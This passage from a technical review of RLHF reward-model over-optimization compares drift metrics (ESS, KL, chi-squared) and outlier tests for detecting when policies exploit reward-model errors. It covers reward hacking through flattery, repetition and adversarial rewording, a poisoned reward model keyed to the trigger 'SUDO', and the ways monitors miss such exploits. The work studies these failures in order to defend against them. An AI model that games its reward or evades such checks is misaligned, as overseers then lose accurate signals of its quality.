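This adjustment guarantees an ESS of at least 85%, so the ESS no longer indicates drift. The stabilized weights in the Chatbot Arena benchmark don't indicate drift either. The chosen α is more informative because it falls as the original weights become more unequal.

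### What carries over to reward models

The rewards in these four studies came from checking answers, so drift did not reduce their accuracy the way it can reduce a reward model's. When training collapsed, the reward fell, which a developer would have noticed without the ESS. During over-optimization, by contrast, the reward keeps rising. The studies therefore show that the ESS can fall before training becomes unstable, but not that a falling ESS can reveal that a reward has become inaccurate.

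The explanation for the collapses doesn't apply to reward model evaluation either. These methods multiply the gradients by the density ratios, so very unequal ratios directly damage the next update. When a developer uses the ratios only to evaluate a reward model, unequal ratios make the estimate noisier but do not change the reward model or the policy. A low ESS for the labelling gap is therefore not evidence that the reward model is wrong.

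The threshold of one half would also be a poor alarm for the labelling gap. Li and colleagues computed the ESS over tokens, so it does not fall just because responses are long, but a reward model scores whole responses. When the token ESS reached one half, the average log ratio was −0.15 per token, which would add up to −15 over 100 tokens. Under the normal approximation, the ESS for whole responses would then be about one ten-trillionth of the number of labels.

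Even for whole responses, an ESS of one half indicates very little drift. Selecting the best of four responses reduces the ESS to 44%, and such mild selection usually improves quality. An alarm set at one half would probably go off early in most RLHF runs and stay on.

False alarms also matter more for the labelling gap. In Li and colleagues' experiments, copying new weights to the sampler took at most 1.5 seconds in runs of about 75 minutes. The equivalent response for a reward model is to collect new labels, which is too expensive to do at every alarm.

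A high batch ESS is little evidence that the reward is sound. In one of Fakoor and colleagues' experiments, every training response was fresh and limited to 1,024 tokens. Training raised the model's score on a mathematics competition from 2.9% to 16.5% when the test allowed 4,096 tokens, but lowered it from 37.1% to 16.5% when the test allowed 16,384. The answer key was correct throughout, but the reward measured performance only on short responses. The batch ESS cannot detect this kind of mismatch because it only compares two sets of token probabilities.

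A small labelling gap does not rule out a problem either. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out that a policy can exploit a feature such as a flattering tone with little effect on its overall KL divergence.

The batch ESS could still help a developer find the cause of a decline in response quality. If quality falls just after the batch ESS collapses, unstable training is a likely cause, and fresher samples or smaller updates may fix it. If quality falls while the batch ESS stays near normal and the reward keeps rising, the reward model is a more likely cause, and checking it requires labels on the current policy's responses.

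## Can tests for unfamiliar outputs identify where the reward model is wrong?

A developer who cannot collect fresh labels at every checkpoint can still check whether the current policy's responses resemble the ones the reward model learned from. This check flags responses outside the effective support (the kinds of response common enough to appear in the labelled data), because the reward model has to extrapolate to score them. It does not estimate how good the responses are.

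Tests for unfamiliar outputs can find only some of the reward model's errors. In the toy case with short, medium and long responses, the reward model badly overrated long responses even though the labelled data included them, so a test for unfamiliar outputs would flag none of them. It could also flag a new kind of response that the reward model scores correctly. The value of these tests therefore depends on how much more often reward models fail on unfamiliar responses than on familiar ones.

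### Rare tokens

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured this difference in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*. Their training method, Behavior-Supported Policy Optimization (BSPO), needs an estimate of how likely each token of a response would be in the reward data. A typical reward model is a language model with a scoring layer in place of the layer that predicts the next token. Dai and colleagues keep both layers, and train the scoring layer on preferences as usual and the other to predict each token of the labelled responses. The same model can then score a response and estimate its token probabilities.

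In theory, a token is unsupported if its probability in the reward data is zero. A language model never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so in practice a token counts as unsupported if its probability is below 0.0001. A response counts as unsupported if it contains even one such token.

Dai and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter gold model to relabel 30,000 examples from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. They trained smaller reward models on these labels, then used those reward models to train Alpaca-7B, an open language model. To test the reward models' accuracy, they ran ordinary reinforcement learning three times with different random seeds. They paired each response from training with the initial model's response to the same prompt and checked whether the reward model and the gold model preferred the same one.

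| Run | Accuracy on supported responses | Accuracy on unsupported responses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.9% | 58.1% |
| 2 | 71.6% | 62.3% |
| 3 | 74.8% | 59.0% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Accuracy on supported responses was close to the reward model's accuracy on its test set. The share of unsupported responses grew during training, and the number of unsupported tokens per response rose sharply as over-optimization began.

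Rare tokens may not explain all of the large drop in accuracy. Unsupported responses came disproportionately from late in training, when the policy had spent the most time exploiting the reward model. They were probably also longer, because every extra token is another chance to fall below the cut-off, and ordinary reinforcement learning pushed responses close to the 512-token limit. Comparing supported and unsupported responses of the same length from the same training step would separate these effects.

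Even if the difference is real, the test identifies individual errors poorly. Averaged over the three runs, the reward model misranks 26% of supported pairs and 40% of unsupported ones. If half the responses are unsupported, the test flags 61% of the errors, but the reward model ranks 60% of the flagged pairs correctly. The share of unsupported responses in a batch is more informative. If that share rises from 10% to 90% and the two accuracies stay the same, overall accuracy falls from 73% to 61%. Accuracy also counts underrated responses as errors, whereas over-optimization depends on overrated ones.

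### Is one rare token enough?

Dai and colleagues argue that a language model generates each token based on all the previous ones, so one unfamiliar token makes the rest of the response unfamiliar. The earlier experiment with a fixed sampler offers some support, because very rare tokens accounted for most of the divergence after training collapsed. A single odd token can begin a new kind of response even if everything after it is predictable. Repetition is probably an example, because language models confidently predict a phrase once it has appeared several times.

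But the criterion becomes stricter as responses get longer. If 0.1% of the tokens in ordinary text from the reward data fall below the cut-off, a 100-token response has about a 10% chance of containing at least one such token, and a 512-token response has a 40% chance. If 1% do, the chances are 63% and 99%. The test would therefore flag a policy that had only started writing longer answers, and it might also flag one that mentioned more unusual names.

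The test can also miss a large drift made up of common tokens. In the toy language of A's and B's, neither token is ever rare, so the test flags nothing even at a drift of 8.2 nats. Averaging over all tokens, as target-typicality coverage does, removes much of the dependence on length but dilutes the effect of any single token. A token with a probability of one in a million adds only about 0.03 nats to the average for a 500-token response.

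BSPO uses the criterion to steer training. When the policy picks an unsupported token, the method sets the predicted future reward to a fixed minimum and leaves the predictions for supported tokens unchanged. Cut-offs from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁶ worked well, while 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁷ slowed improvement. The gold score kept rising under BSPO with reward models of three sizes, whereas most of the alternatives over-optimized. The alternatives included a KL penalty and combinations of several reward models.

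Dai and colleagues also ran a test without a gold model, using the original UltraFeedback labels for the reward model and GPT-4o as the judge. After 79 steps of ordinary reinforcement learning, the policy beat the initial model in 51% of comparisons. After 158 steps it won 47%, although the reward model's score kept rising. With BSPO, the win rates were 58% and 62%.

These results are indirect evidence that rare tokens contribute to over-optimization, since discouraging them largely prevented it. BSPO also kept responses shorter than ordinary reinforcement learning did, which may explain part of the improvement. Dai and colleagues concede that the method assumes a well-trained reward model, and that unfamiliar prompts need separate treatment because every response to them may be unfamiliar to the reward model.

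### Outliers inside the reward model

A response can be made of common tokens and still be unusual as a whole. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) looks for such responses using a reward model's internal representation. Its reward model, InfoRM, compresses each prompt and response into a vector of 128 or 256 numbers and computes the score from that vector alone. Training optimizes the vector to predict the annotators' choices and penalizes any other information it retains about the text. This technique, called an information bottleneck, is meant to discard features irrelevant to preferences, such as length for its own sake.

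Miao and colleagues collect the vectors of the initial policy's responses and calculate their mean m and covariance matrix C. For a new response with vector s, they compute the Mahalanobis distance:

D = √((s − m)ᵀ C⁻¹ (s − m)).

For a single number, D is the distance from the mean in standard deviations. For a vector, D also accounts for correlations and gives more weight to directions in which the initial responses vary little. If one coordinate has a standard deviation of 1 and another has 0.1, a change of 0.5 counts as half a standard deviation in the first and five in the second. In a comparison on one dataset, D separated the suspect responses much better than straight-line distance or the angle between vectors did.

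If the initial vectors follow a normal distribution in k dimensions, D² follows a chi-squared distribution with k degrees of freedom. A response is an outlier if this distribution gives a probability below 1% to a distance at least as large as the response's. The *Mahalanobis Outlier Probability* (MOP) is the share of the current policy's responses that are outliers. The initial policy should have a MOP of about 1%.

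When the vectors have many dimensions, small changes in each one can together raise the MOP substantially. For k = 128, the typical distance is about 11.3 and the cut-off is 13.0. If the current policy's vectors had the same mean but were 10% more spread out in every direction, the MOP would rise from 1% to about 24%. That would reflect a real change in the outputs, but not necessarily a harmful one.

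The actual false alarm rate may also differ from 1%. Miao and colleagues make the initial vectors look more normally distributed by filtering out those far from the rest, which shrinks C and causes more ordinary responses to exceed the cut-off. They also transform the vectors in a way that makes outliers more distinct. A developer would therefore need to measure the false alarm rate on new responses from the initial policy.

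### What the outlier experiments found

The experiments covered four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and prompts from 15 datasets. To identify reward hacking, in which responses exploit flaws in the reward model, Miao and colleagues asked GPT-4 to flag any response that was severely repetitive, needlessly cautious or off topic. In each model and dataset, the flagged responses lay far from the initial policy's responses, while the trained policy's other responses stayed close to them. Miao and colleagues show this separation in plots but do not report a detection rate or a false alarm rate.

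The labels make the task easier than it would be in practice. Repetition, needless refusals and digressions look different from the initial policy's normal answers, so a test for unusual responses should find them. A fluent answer with an invented citation meets none of GPT-4's three criteria, so it would count as normal in these experiments even if the reward model scored it far too highly.

Miao and colleagues treat the rise in MOP as a sign that reward hacking has begun, but they do not measure whether it comes before or after quality starts to fall. The MOP stayed low early in training and rose sharply later. With an ordinary reward model, the policy's win rate against the initial model, as judged by GPT-4, also fell in the later stages.

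An earlier version of the work suggests that detection may be delayed. In *InfoRM*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) grouped the current policy's vectors into clusters and measured the distance from each cluster's centre to the nearest response from the initial policy. They multiplied each distance by the number of responses in the cluster and summed the results to get an index. On one set of prompts, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700, when clusters of outliers appeared. They list "some latency" among the index's limitations, which is plausible because it depends on new responses forming their own cluster.

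The best evidence that the MOP rises early enough to be useful comes from an early-stopping test with Llama 2 7B. Stopping training when the MOP indicated a problem produced a much better policy than training to the end, and a better one than training with a KL penalty. A comparison with stopping at a fixed step would show how much of this benefit came from the signal rather than from shorter training.

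The detector can be a different model from the reward model that trains the policy. Miao and colleagues also used InfoRM to monitor policies trained against ordinary reward models. They could not use those models' own vectors, because outliers among the vectors did not reliably match the responses GPT-4 had flagged.

### Why distance is not error

The MOP compares new responses with the initial policy's responses, not with the responses used to train the reward model. In these experiments, the initial policies were trained on ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, while the reward models were trained on preference data published by Anthropic. A policy could therefore move away from its starting point and towards the preference data, which would raise the MOP even as the reward model became more reliable. Computing m and C from the responses in the preference data would remove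 this problem.

Miao and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect a link between distance and error. Suppose the true reward is a linear function of the vector, θᵀs, and the labels determine θ only approximately, so that the estimate θ̂ satisfies

(θ − θ̂)ᵀ C (θ − θ̂) ≤ B

for some constant B. If the vectors have mean zero, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then limits the reward model's error on a response:

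|θᵀs − θ̂ᵀs| ≤ √B × D.

Doubling the distance doubles the largest possible error, but the actual error can still be zero. A large D therefore means the labels leave the reward uncertain. This is a reason to check the response, but it isn't evidence that the score is wrong.

The result depends on assumptions that are doubtful here. It assumes the labelled responses were sampled from the initial policy, which they were not. It also assumes the vector contains everything that affects the true reward. If the bottleneck has discarded information about whether a citation is real, an answer with a fake citation can have a small distance and a large error.

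Miao and colleagues also subtracted a multiple of D from the reward during training, which further improved the policies and kept the MOP low. The MOP then no longer works as an independent warning, because the policy learns to keep D small whether or not its answers are good. Counting unsupported tokens during a BSPO run has the same weakness.

### Training a classifier to tell old from new

Another test needs no access to model internals. The developer mixes labelled responses with an equal number from the current policy, trains a classifier to tell them apart, and measures its accuracy on held-out responses. If the two sets come from the same distribution, no classifier can do better than 50% on average. With 1,000 held-out responses, an accuracy of 53.2% is two standard errors above chance, so the test can detect mild drift.

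The classifier also provides an estimate of the density ratio. Let c(y) be its predicted probability that response y came from the current policy. The best possible prediction is

c(y) = π(y) / (π(y) + μ(y)), and therefore w(y) = c(y) / (1 − c(y)).

For type B in the earlier example, the best prediction is 0.8/(0.8 + 0.1) = 0.89, which gives the correct weight of 8. Xiang and colleagues estimated their weights with a classifier.

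The estimate gets worse when the responses become easy to tell apart. Under the normal approximation for log weights, the best possible accuracy in telling them apart is Φ(√(KL/2)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| KL divergence (nats) | Best possible accuracy | Expected errors on 2,000 held-out responses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 480 |
| 5 | 94% | 114 |
| 10 | 98.7% | 25 |
| 20 | 99.92% | 2 |

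The classifier's accuracy barely changes between 10 and 20 nats, although the typical weight of a current response rises from about 22,000 to 485 million. A prediction of 0.99 implies a weight of 99, while 0.9999 implies 9,999, and it is hard to tell the two apart with a few thousand examples. If the classifier separates its training examples perfectly, training can keep reducing the loss by pushing its predictions closer to 0 or 1, so the weights depend more on when training stops than on the policies.

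Telescoping density-ratio estimation replaces this comparison with several harder-to-separate ones. It places intermediate distributions p₁, …, p_m between the two policies, trains a classifier on each neighbouring pair, and multiplies the resulting ratios:

π/μ = (p₁/μ) × (p₂/p₁) × … × (π/p_m).

Saved checkpoints from the training run could serve as the intermediate distributions. Suppose the policy has moved steadily in one direction and is now 10 nats from the labelling policy. Since KL divergence grows with the square of the distance, dividing the path into five equal steps leaves about 0.4 nats per step. The best possible accuracy at telling neighbouring distributions apart is then 67%, compared with 98.7% for the two endpoints, so every classifier has enough overlap to learn from.

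When telescoping is used to reweight old labels, the classifier for the last two checkpoints must extrapolate, because it has to estimate ratios for old responses that neither checkpoint is likely to write. More accurate ratios also don't solve the variance problem, which affects even exact weights. A developer with reliable log-probabilities from both policies can compute the exact ratios directly and doesn't need telescoping.

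A classifier is more useful when the old responses came from several models or from people, and no log-probabilities exist. It can also use just a few features, such as length and format, in which case it estimates the less extreme, summary-based weights described earlier. But high accuracy alone is weak evidence of a problem, because a classifier could reach 100% if the new policy opened every answer with the same harmless phrase.

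### Using the policy's hidden states

A policy's hidden states, the internal activations it produces while processing text, may contain information that a reward model misses. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* found that, in the deeper layers, responses with the same preference label had more similar hidden states than responses with different labels. Its method, R2M, passes the current policy's hidden states to the reward model along with the text. After each policy update, R2M retrains the small part of the reward model that combines the two.

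With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy, the ordinary reward model was 72.3% accurate on the UltraFeedback test set. R2M was 69.2% accurate before this retraining and 78.6% afterwards. Replacing the hidden states with random noise reduced the trained policy's length-adjusted win rate on a chat benchmark from 34.5% to 25.4%.

R2M is designed to improve the reward model's scores and does not produce a warning when they are wrong. It retrains the reward model without new labels, treating the response that the model scores highest for each prompt as the winner and the lowest-scoring one as the loser. If the reward model already overrates apologies, this retraining could strengthen the error. The gain in accuracy does not rule that out, because it was measured on a fixed dataset and not on the new policy's own responses.

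A developer could instead look for outliers among the policy's hidden states. However, the policy's weights change during training, so its hidden states change even when it reads the same text. A large distance could therefore reflect a change inside the model with no change in what it writes. The Mahalanobis test avoids this ambiguity by passing the responses through a frozen model.

### What each test requires

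| Test | Reference responses | Access needed | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare tokens | Reward model's training data | Token probabilities from a model trained on that data | Drift made up of common tokens |
| Mahalanobis outliers | Initial policy's outputs | Internal vectors of an information-bottleneck reward model | Features absent from the vector |
| Classifier | Any set of old responses | Samples only | The size of the drift once the sets are easy to separate |

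Unlike exact density ratios, these tests do not need log-probabilities from the labelling policy, so they can work with labelled data from many sources. They also need no new labels, but this means they cannot confirm that a flagged response has the wrong score.

Tests for unfamiliar outputs could help a developer decide which responses to label. At the average accuracies from Dai and colleagues' three runs, a developer who labelled only unsupported responses would find about 40 misranked pairs per 100. A random sample would yield about 27 if a tenth of responses were unsupported, and about 39 if nine-tenths were. The test is therefore worth using in the first case but adds almost nothing in the second. Labelling only unsupported responses would also overstate the overall error rate, so the developer would still need to label a random sample too.

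## When do policy drift and reward model failure come apart?

Policy drift and reward model failure tend to occur together, as the lower accuracy on unsupported responses suggests, but either can occur without the other. A warning based on how far the policy has moved therefore gives a false alarm if the policy has changed but the reward model still scores its responses correctly. It misses a failure if the reward model's scores are wrong although the policy has barely moved.

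### Flattery and formatting

Suppose the labelling policy, μ, opens 1% of its answers with a flattering sentence and the current policy, π, opens all of its answers that way, with no other change. Each flattering answer has a density ratio of 100, so the KL divergence is ln 100, or 4.6 nats. If the reward model overrates flattering answers by one point and scores the rest correctly, its mean error rises from 0.01 under μ to 1 under π.

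Now suppose a long answer has 72 places where μ chooses equally often between two equivalent forms, such as a dash and a colon, and π always makes the same choice. Each choice costs ln 2, or 0.69 nats, and together they cost 50 nats. If the reward model gives both forms the same score, its mean error does not change at all. (The cost is this high only if μ makes each choice independently. A language model that has used one dash will probably use another, so a consistent change of format may cost much less.)

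No threshold on the KL divergence can flag the flattery without also flagging the formatting. A threshold of 10 nats would flag only the formatting, and one of 4 nats would flag both. The density ratio measures how improbable a change was under the old policy, not whether the change affects the reward.

The weighted residual does take the reward into account. The change in mean error equals the covariance between the weights and the errors. For the formatting change, this covariance is zero however large the weights are. For the flattery change, 1,000 old labels would include about ten flattering answers, all overrated by a point, which is enough to reveal the problem. If π makes both changes at once, the formatting change makes the whole-response weights unusable, and the developer would need weights based on a summary of the response, such as whether it opens with flattery.

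### A reward that stayed accurate

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* contains a likely example of a false alarm. Its reward is a judge's estimate of the probability that a maths answer is correct. The judge is a 27-billion-parameter language model with an output layer trained to choose between stated options. Before training the policy, the researchers fitted two parameters to 1,024 labelled answers to adjust the judge's probabilities, then froze those parameters. Four other models had written the answers, so the policy, Qwen3-1.7B, differed from them from the first training step.

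The researchers used an answer key to check all 25,600 responses in each training run, without letting the key affect the reward. Over 100 steps, the policy's accuracy on a held-out test rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, and its average answer grew from 837 to 1,056 tokens. Throughout, the average reward stayed between 0.04 and 0.06 below the true accuracy. An almost constant gap does little harm, because the training method subtracts the average reward of the eight answers to each prompt from each answer's reward. The judge also ranked answers well, scoring a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one about 96% of the time.

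The study reports no KL divergence. But if a different model wrote answers of several hundred tokens, it would almost certainly diverge by many nats from the models that wrote the labelled answers, so a drift alarm would probably have gone off before training began.

Reward failure was less likely in this experiment because the judge was much larger than the policy, the answers were either right or wrong, and 100 steps gave the policy little time to find an exploit. The result comes from one run with one small policy, so it shows that a reward can remain reliable when the policy drifts, but not how often this happens.

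The same judge was less accurate in a run restricted to 1,758 problems that the untrained policy usually failed. It gave an average reward of 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were correct. The share of wrong answers that it judged correct stayed at 9–10% throughout training, which suggests that the choice of problems, not the changes in the policy, caused the error. The policy still improved by 1.9 points on the held-out test because the judge ranked most correct answers above wrong ones. A gap between the average reward and the share of correct answers is therefore an imperfect sign of harm, even when fresh labels confirm the gap.

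### Large errors with almost no drift

Kwa and colleagues analyse the clearest theoretical case of a miss, heavy-tailed error, in which the probability that the error exceeds t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows.

For example, suppose the reward model's error exceeds t with probability 1/t³ under μ, and π raises the probability of those responses to 1/t but otherwise matches μ.

| Error level t | Share of responses under μ | Share under π | Rise in mean error | KL divergence (nats) | χ² |
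|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 1% | 1.5 | 0.08 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 1 in a trillion | 0.01% | 1.5 | 0.002 | 10,000 |

Mean error rises by the same amount in both rows, but the second policy has a much smaller KL divergence from μ because it exploits a larger error less often. If the error had an exponential tail, exceeding t with probability e^−t, the same construction would raise the mean error by about 1 and give a KL divergence of nearly 1 nat at either level.

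If the errors have light tails, the possible rise in mean error shrinks to zero as the KL divergence does, but not very quickly. If the errors are normal with standard deviation σ, a policy at KL divergence K can raise the mean error by up to σ√(2K). A drift of 0.02 nats allows a rise of 0.2σ, and 0.5 nats allows a rise of σ.

Even 100,000 old labels would probably include no example of the exploit in the first row. But a sample of 500 new responses would contain about five with errors above 100, while ordinary errors are around 1 or 2. A developer might therefore notice this failure by looking at the highest scores, without any labels.

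Kwa and colleagues also searched for such exploits in a 7-billion-parameter reward model, using an algorithm that edits tokens to raise the score. A policy that produced their best sequence 1% of the time would raise the average score by less than 0.03, despite a large KL divergence of 13.35 nats. They could not search every sequence, so a better exploit may exist. A reward with fixed limits, such as a probability, cannot have this problem, but they warn that imposing limits can distort the goal if the true stakes are sometimes very large, as in stock trading.

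### Light tails are not enough

Kwa and colleagues prove that when the reward model's errors are light-tailed, weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit. Their proof assumes that the true reward has no upper limit and that the errors are independent of it, which is doubtful in practice.

An example adapted from their paper shows what happens without it. True quality is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The reward model scores responses exactly if their quality is above 1 or below −1, and adds a normal error with mean 0 and standard deviation 2 to the rest. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality.

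If the policy gives only responses that score above 1, their average quality is 0.74. Raising the cut-off to 3 lowers the average to 0.34, because most of the very high scores belong to mediocre responses with large errors. The KL divergence is 1 nat at the first cut-off and 3 nats at the second, so average quality falls by more than half within a range of drift that many developers would consider mild. Kwa and colleagues suggest that a similar dependence between error and quality explains why Gao and colleagues found over-optimization even with light-tailed errors.

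### What chi-squared divergence guarantees

The chi-squared divergence, χ² (the variance of the density ratio under μ), gives a guarantee that KL does not. A covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations, so

|change in mean error| ≤ σₑ√χ²,

where σₑ is the standard deviation of the reward model's error under μ. In the flattery example, χ² is 99 and σₑ is 0.0995, so the limit is 0.99, exactly the change that occurs. In the heavy-tailed table, χ² rises as the KL divergence falls. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, explain the difference by how each measure treats a large ratio. The KL penalty on a response grows with the logarithm of its ratio, while the χ² penalty grows with the ratio itself.

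They use χ² to bound the true reward. Let c be the correlation between the reward model's score and the true reward on the labelling policy's responses. Let p be the rise in the average score, measured in standard deviations of the score under μ. Then the rise in true reward, in its own standard deviations, is at least

(p − √((1 − c²)χ²)) / c.

With a correlation of 0.9 and χ² = 1, the score must rise by more than 0.44 standard deviations before the formula guarantees any improvement. A rise of 0.7 guarantees an improvement of 0.29.

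Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, object that this guarantee is weak in the worst case. They consider every true reward that has the given correlation with the score, find the one that is worst for the policy, and obtain the lower bound

cp − √(1 − c²) × √(χ² − p²).

In the same example, it guarantees 0.32 instead of 0.29. However, both bounds become positive when p exceeds √((1 − c²)χ²), so a developer who used either one to decide whether training was still safe would stop at the same time.

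Both bounds also require overlap, because nothing constrains the true reward of responses that μ never gives, as Liu and colleagues point out. The errors must have finite variance, because otherwise σₑ is infinite and the limit is useless. The heavy-tailed example satisfies this condition, but errors with tail probability 1/t² would not.

Length is a bigger obstacle in practice. For the harmless formatting, χ² is about 5 × 10²¹. If σₑ is 0.1, the formula allows the mean error to change by about 7 billion, although the actual change is zero. Since 1 + χ² is approximately n/ESS in a large sample, guaranteeing that the mean error has changed by at most 0.1σₑ requires an ESS of at least 99% of n. Under the normal approximation, this corresponds to a KL divergence of at most 0.005 nats. At larger divergences, a χ² alarm sensitive enough to prevent misses will also raise a great many false alarms.

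Laidlaw and colleagues used χ² as a training penalty rather than to detect reward model failure. In their RLHF experiment, a larger reward model supplied the true reward. They report the median of five runs at the best penalty strength.

| Penalty | True reward | Standard deviation across runs |
|---|---|---|
| χ² | 16.94 | 0.07 |
| KL | 16.81 | 0.27 |
| None | 9.16 | 0.80 |
| Untrained policy | 16.37 | 0 |

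Each penalty prevented the collapse. The difference between them is smaller than the variation among the KL runs, so the experiment does not show that χ² tracks harm better than KL in language models.

Laidlaw and colleagues' simulation of insulin dosing shows that comparing only the policies' actions can also miss a failure. A policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step chose doses close to the original policy's, but the patients' glucose levels moved far outside the healthy range. The small differences accumulated because each dose affected the patient's later condition. They therefore recommend comparing the situations that the policies reach as well as their actions. The two comparisons are equivalent for a chatbot that answers a single prompt, but they can differ for language models that use tools or hold long conversations.

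### Nearly perfect on the old data

A reward model can have a tiny average error on the old responses and still produce a terrible policy. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, give an example with four possible responses. With 1,000 comparisons, it looks like this:

| Response | Probability under μ | True reward | Predicted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
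| A | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.05% | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0.05% | 0 | 1 |
| D | 49.9% | 0 | 0 |

The comparisons have a 13.5% chance of including neither B nor C. If they include neither, the true and predicted rewards fit the data equally well. The mean squared error under μ is only 0.001, but a policy that maximizes the predicted reward always gives C, which has a predicted reward of 1 and a true reward of 0.

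Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that for any fixed average error above zero, there are data distributions under which a reward model with that error can lead to a policy with high regret (true reward far below the best achievable). If a given distribution covers every response, a small enough error rules this out, but the required error can be extremely small when some responses are rare. They find similar problems when training penalizes the policy for moving away from its starting point.

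In the four-response example, a KL penalty with strength 0.072 leads to a policy that gives A and C about half the time each. Its true reward is 0.25, no better than μ's. Huang and colleagues propose adding a χ² penalty to the KL penalty. At the same strength, the resulting policy gives C only 0.4% of the time and has a true reward of 0.49. A KL penalty twice as strong would have reached 0.47, so in this case the main advantage of χ² is that the developer does not have to choose the strength as carefully.

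Their general guarantee is that the reward model's average error on π's responses is at most a constant times √(1 + χ²) times its typical error on μ's. To keep that typical error small, they assume that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model and that the reward model can represent the true reward. The second assumption excludes the misspecified reward models that Ackermann and colleagues consider. The number of labels required also grows exponentially with the range of the true reward.

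Huang and colleagues tested the method on summarization with a 1-billion-parameter model. They compared it with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on human comparisons without a separate reward model and uses a KL penalty. They used GPT-4o to judge how often each policy's summaries beat a baseline.

| Penalty strength | Passes through the data | Win rate with χ² | Win rate with DPO |
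|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The χ² version was much more robust when the penalty was weak or training was long, though it still got worse after four passes at the usual penalty strength. It also kept the policy closer to its starting point in KL divergence, so part of its advantage may come from allowing less drift rather than from distinguishing harmful drift from harmless drift.

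### Rewording familiar answers

Reward models also make mistakes on ordinary responses. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) tests whether rewording two answers, without changing their meaning, can reverse a reward model's preference between them. The procedure finds the five words or word parts in each answer that most affect the score, and GPT-4o rephrases only those parts. These steps repeat until the preference flips, up to 15 times.

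On a set of harmlessness comparisons, rewording reversed 41.0% of the pairs that an 8-billion-parameter reward model had ranked correctly, and 37.8% for a 4-billion-parameter model. The larger model ranked only 61.9% of the original pairs correctly, so many of its correct rankings probably had small margins. In a second test, the researchers added a warning to the better answer and a sentence calling the worse one helpful and safe. This reversed 36.0% of the larger model's correct rankings, but it is a less convincing test of wording alone, because a warning that an answer may be harmful could reasonably affect a reader's opinion.

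These rewordings came from a search for the reward model's weaknesses, and the study does not measure how likely a policy is to write them. The drift needed to exploit them could still be small. A policy that picks the highest-scoring of eight phrasings of the same answer drifts by at most 1.2 nats. This inflates its scores, but the quality of its answers falls only when the favoured wording makes a bad answer score higher than a good one.

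A reward model's preferences can reverse even when the responses stay the same. The study includes a reward model that other researchers had poisoned during training so that the word "SUDO" in a prompt would reverse its preferences. Adding the word reversed 92.5% of its correct rankings on the harmlessness comparisons. Because the two answers in each pair were unchanged, a test for unfamiliar responses would find nothing unusual.

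Examining the reward model's internal representations may help, depending on which representation the developer uses. For the 8-billion-parameter model, a classifier that used the hidden states from one layer distinguished reworded pairs from the originals only 50.9% of the time, about the same as guessing. Accuracy rose to 94.6% when the classifier used the output of a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses the hidden states as a large set of features, few of them active at once. A test for outliers could therefore miss these rewordings in the hidden states but find them in the autoencoder's features. However, the classifier was trained on examples of successful rewordings, and a developer watching for a new exploit would have no examples of it to train on.

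## Can the same weights repair the reward model?

A developer can also use density ratios to retrain the reward model on its old labels, giving more weight to the responses that the current policy is likely to produce. If this worked, it would mean that the old labels contain usable information about the reward model's errors on new responses, so they might also help warn of those errors. Ackermann and colleagues call the method off-policy corrected reward modelling (OCRM) and report large gains on real text, but their weights were so close to equal that the weighting probably doesn't explain most of the gain.

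### Fitting the reward model to the current policy

The method is meant to address the misspecification problem described earlier. Ackermann and colleagues add that once the policy has changed, updates based on the original reward model generally point in a slightly wrong direction, so even unlimited training may not produce the best policy.

They retrain the reward model by minimizing the average, over the old comparisons, of

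w(winner) × w(loser) × −log σ(r̂(winner) − r̂(loser)).

The annotator's probability of choosing the winner doesn't depend on which policy wrote the responses, so it cancels out of the weight and leaves only the two density ratios.

In the toy case with short, medium and long responses, correcting the reward model with exact weights reverses its slope, so that it predicts 0.95 for short responses, 0.58 for medium ones and 0.21 for long ones. Its average prediction for the current policy is correct, at 0.45, but it badly overrates short responses, so a policy trained against it would move towards them. The correction is therefore reliable only near the current policy, and the developer has to repeat it as the policy changes.

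Retraining after every update would take too much compute, so OCRM works in rounds. The first round is ordinary RLHF, because every ratio is 1 before the policy has changed. After the policy has generated 100,000 training responses, the developer computes the weights and retrains the reward model. For the next round, the developer measures the KL penalty from the current policy instead of the labelling policy, and resets the optimizer and the value network, which predicts future rewards. A two-round run therefore contains only one weighted retraining.

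Ackermann and colleagues tested exact weights on a small problem where each action is a point in a square. Their reward model had only four hidden units, too few to fit the true reward everywhere. With reweighting after every 200,000 samples, the policy came close to the optimum in three rounds, while ordinary training stalled. Reweighting worked here, but each action has only two coordinates, so the weights don't involve the long products of token ratios that make weights on text become extremely large.

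Their error bound shows the difficulty. With probability at least 1 − δ, the retrained reward model's loss on the current policy's responses exceeds the best achievable loss by at most

4WR + WC√((2/n) log(2/δ)),

where W is the largest weight, C is the largest possible loss on one comparison, and n is the number of comparisons. R measures how easily this type of reward model can fit random labels.

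The text experiments used 278,496 comparisons. If scores never differ by more than 2, C is 2.13, and with δ = 5% the second term is about 0.011W. Once W exceeds about 63, that term alone is larger than 0.69, the loss of a reward model that gives every response the same score, so the bound is uninformative. Two responses with density ratios of 8 are enough to make W that large.

### Results on text

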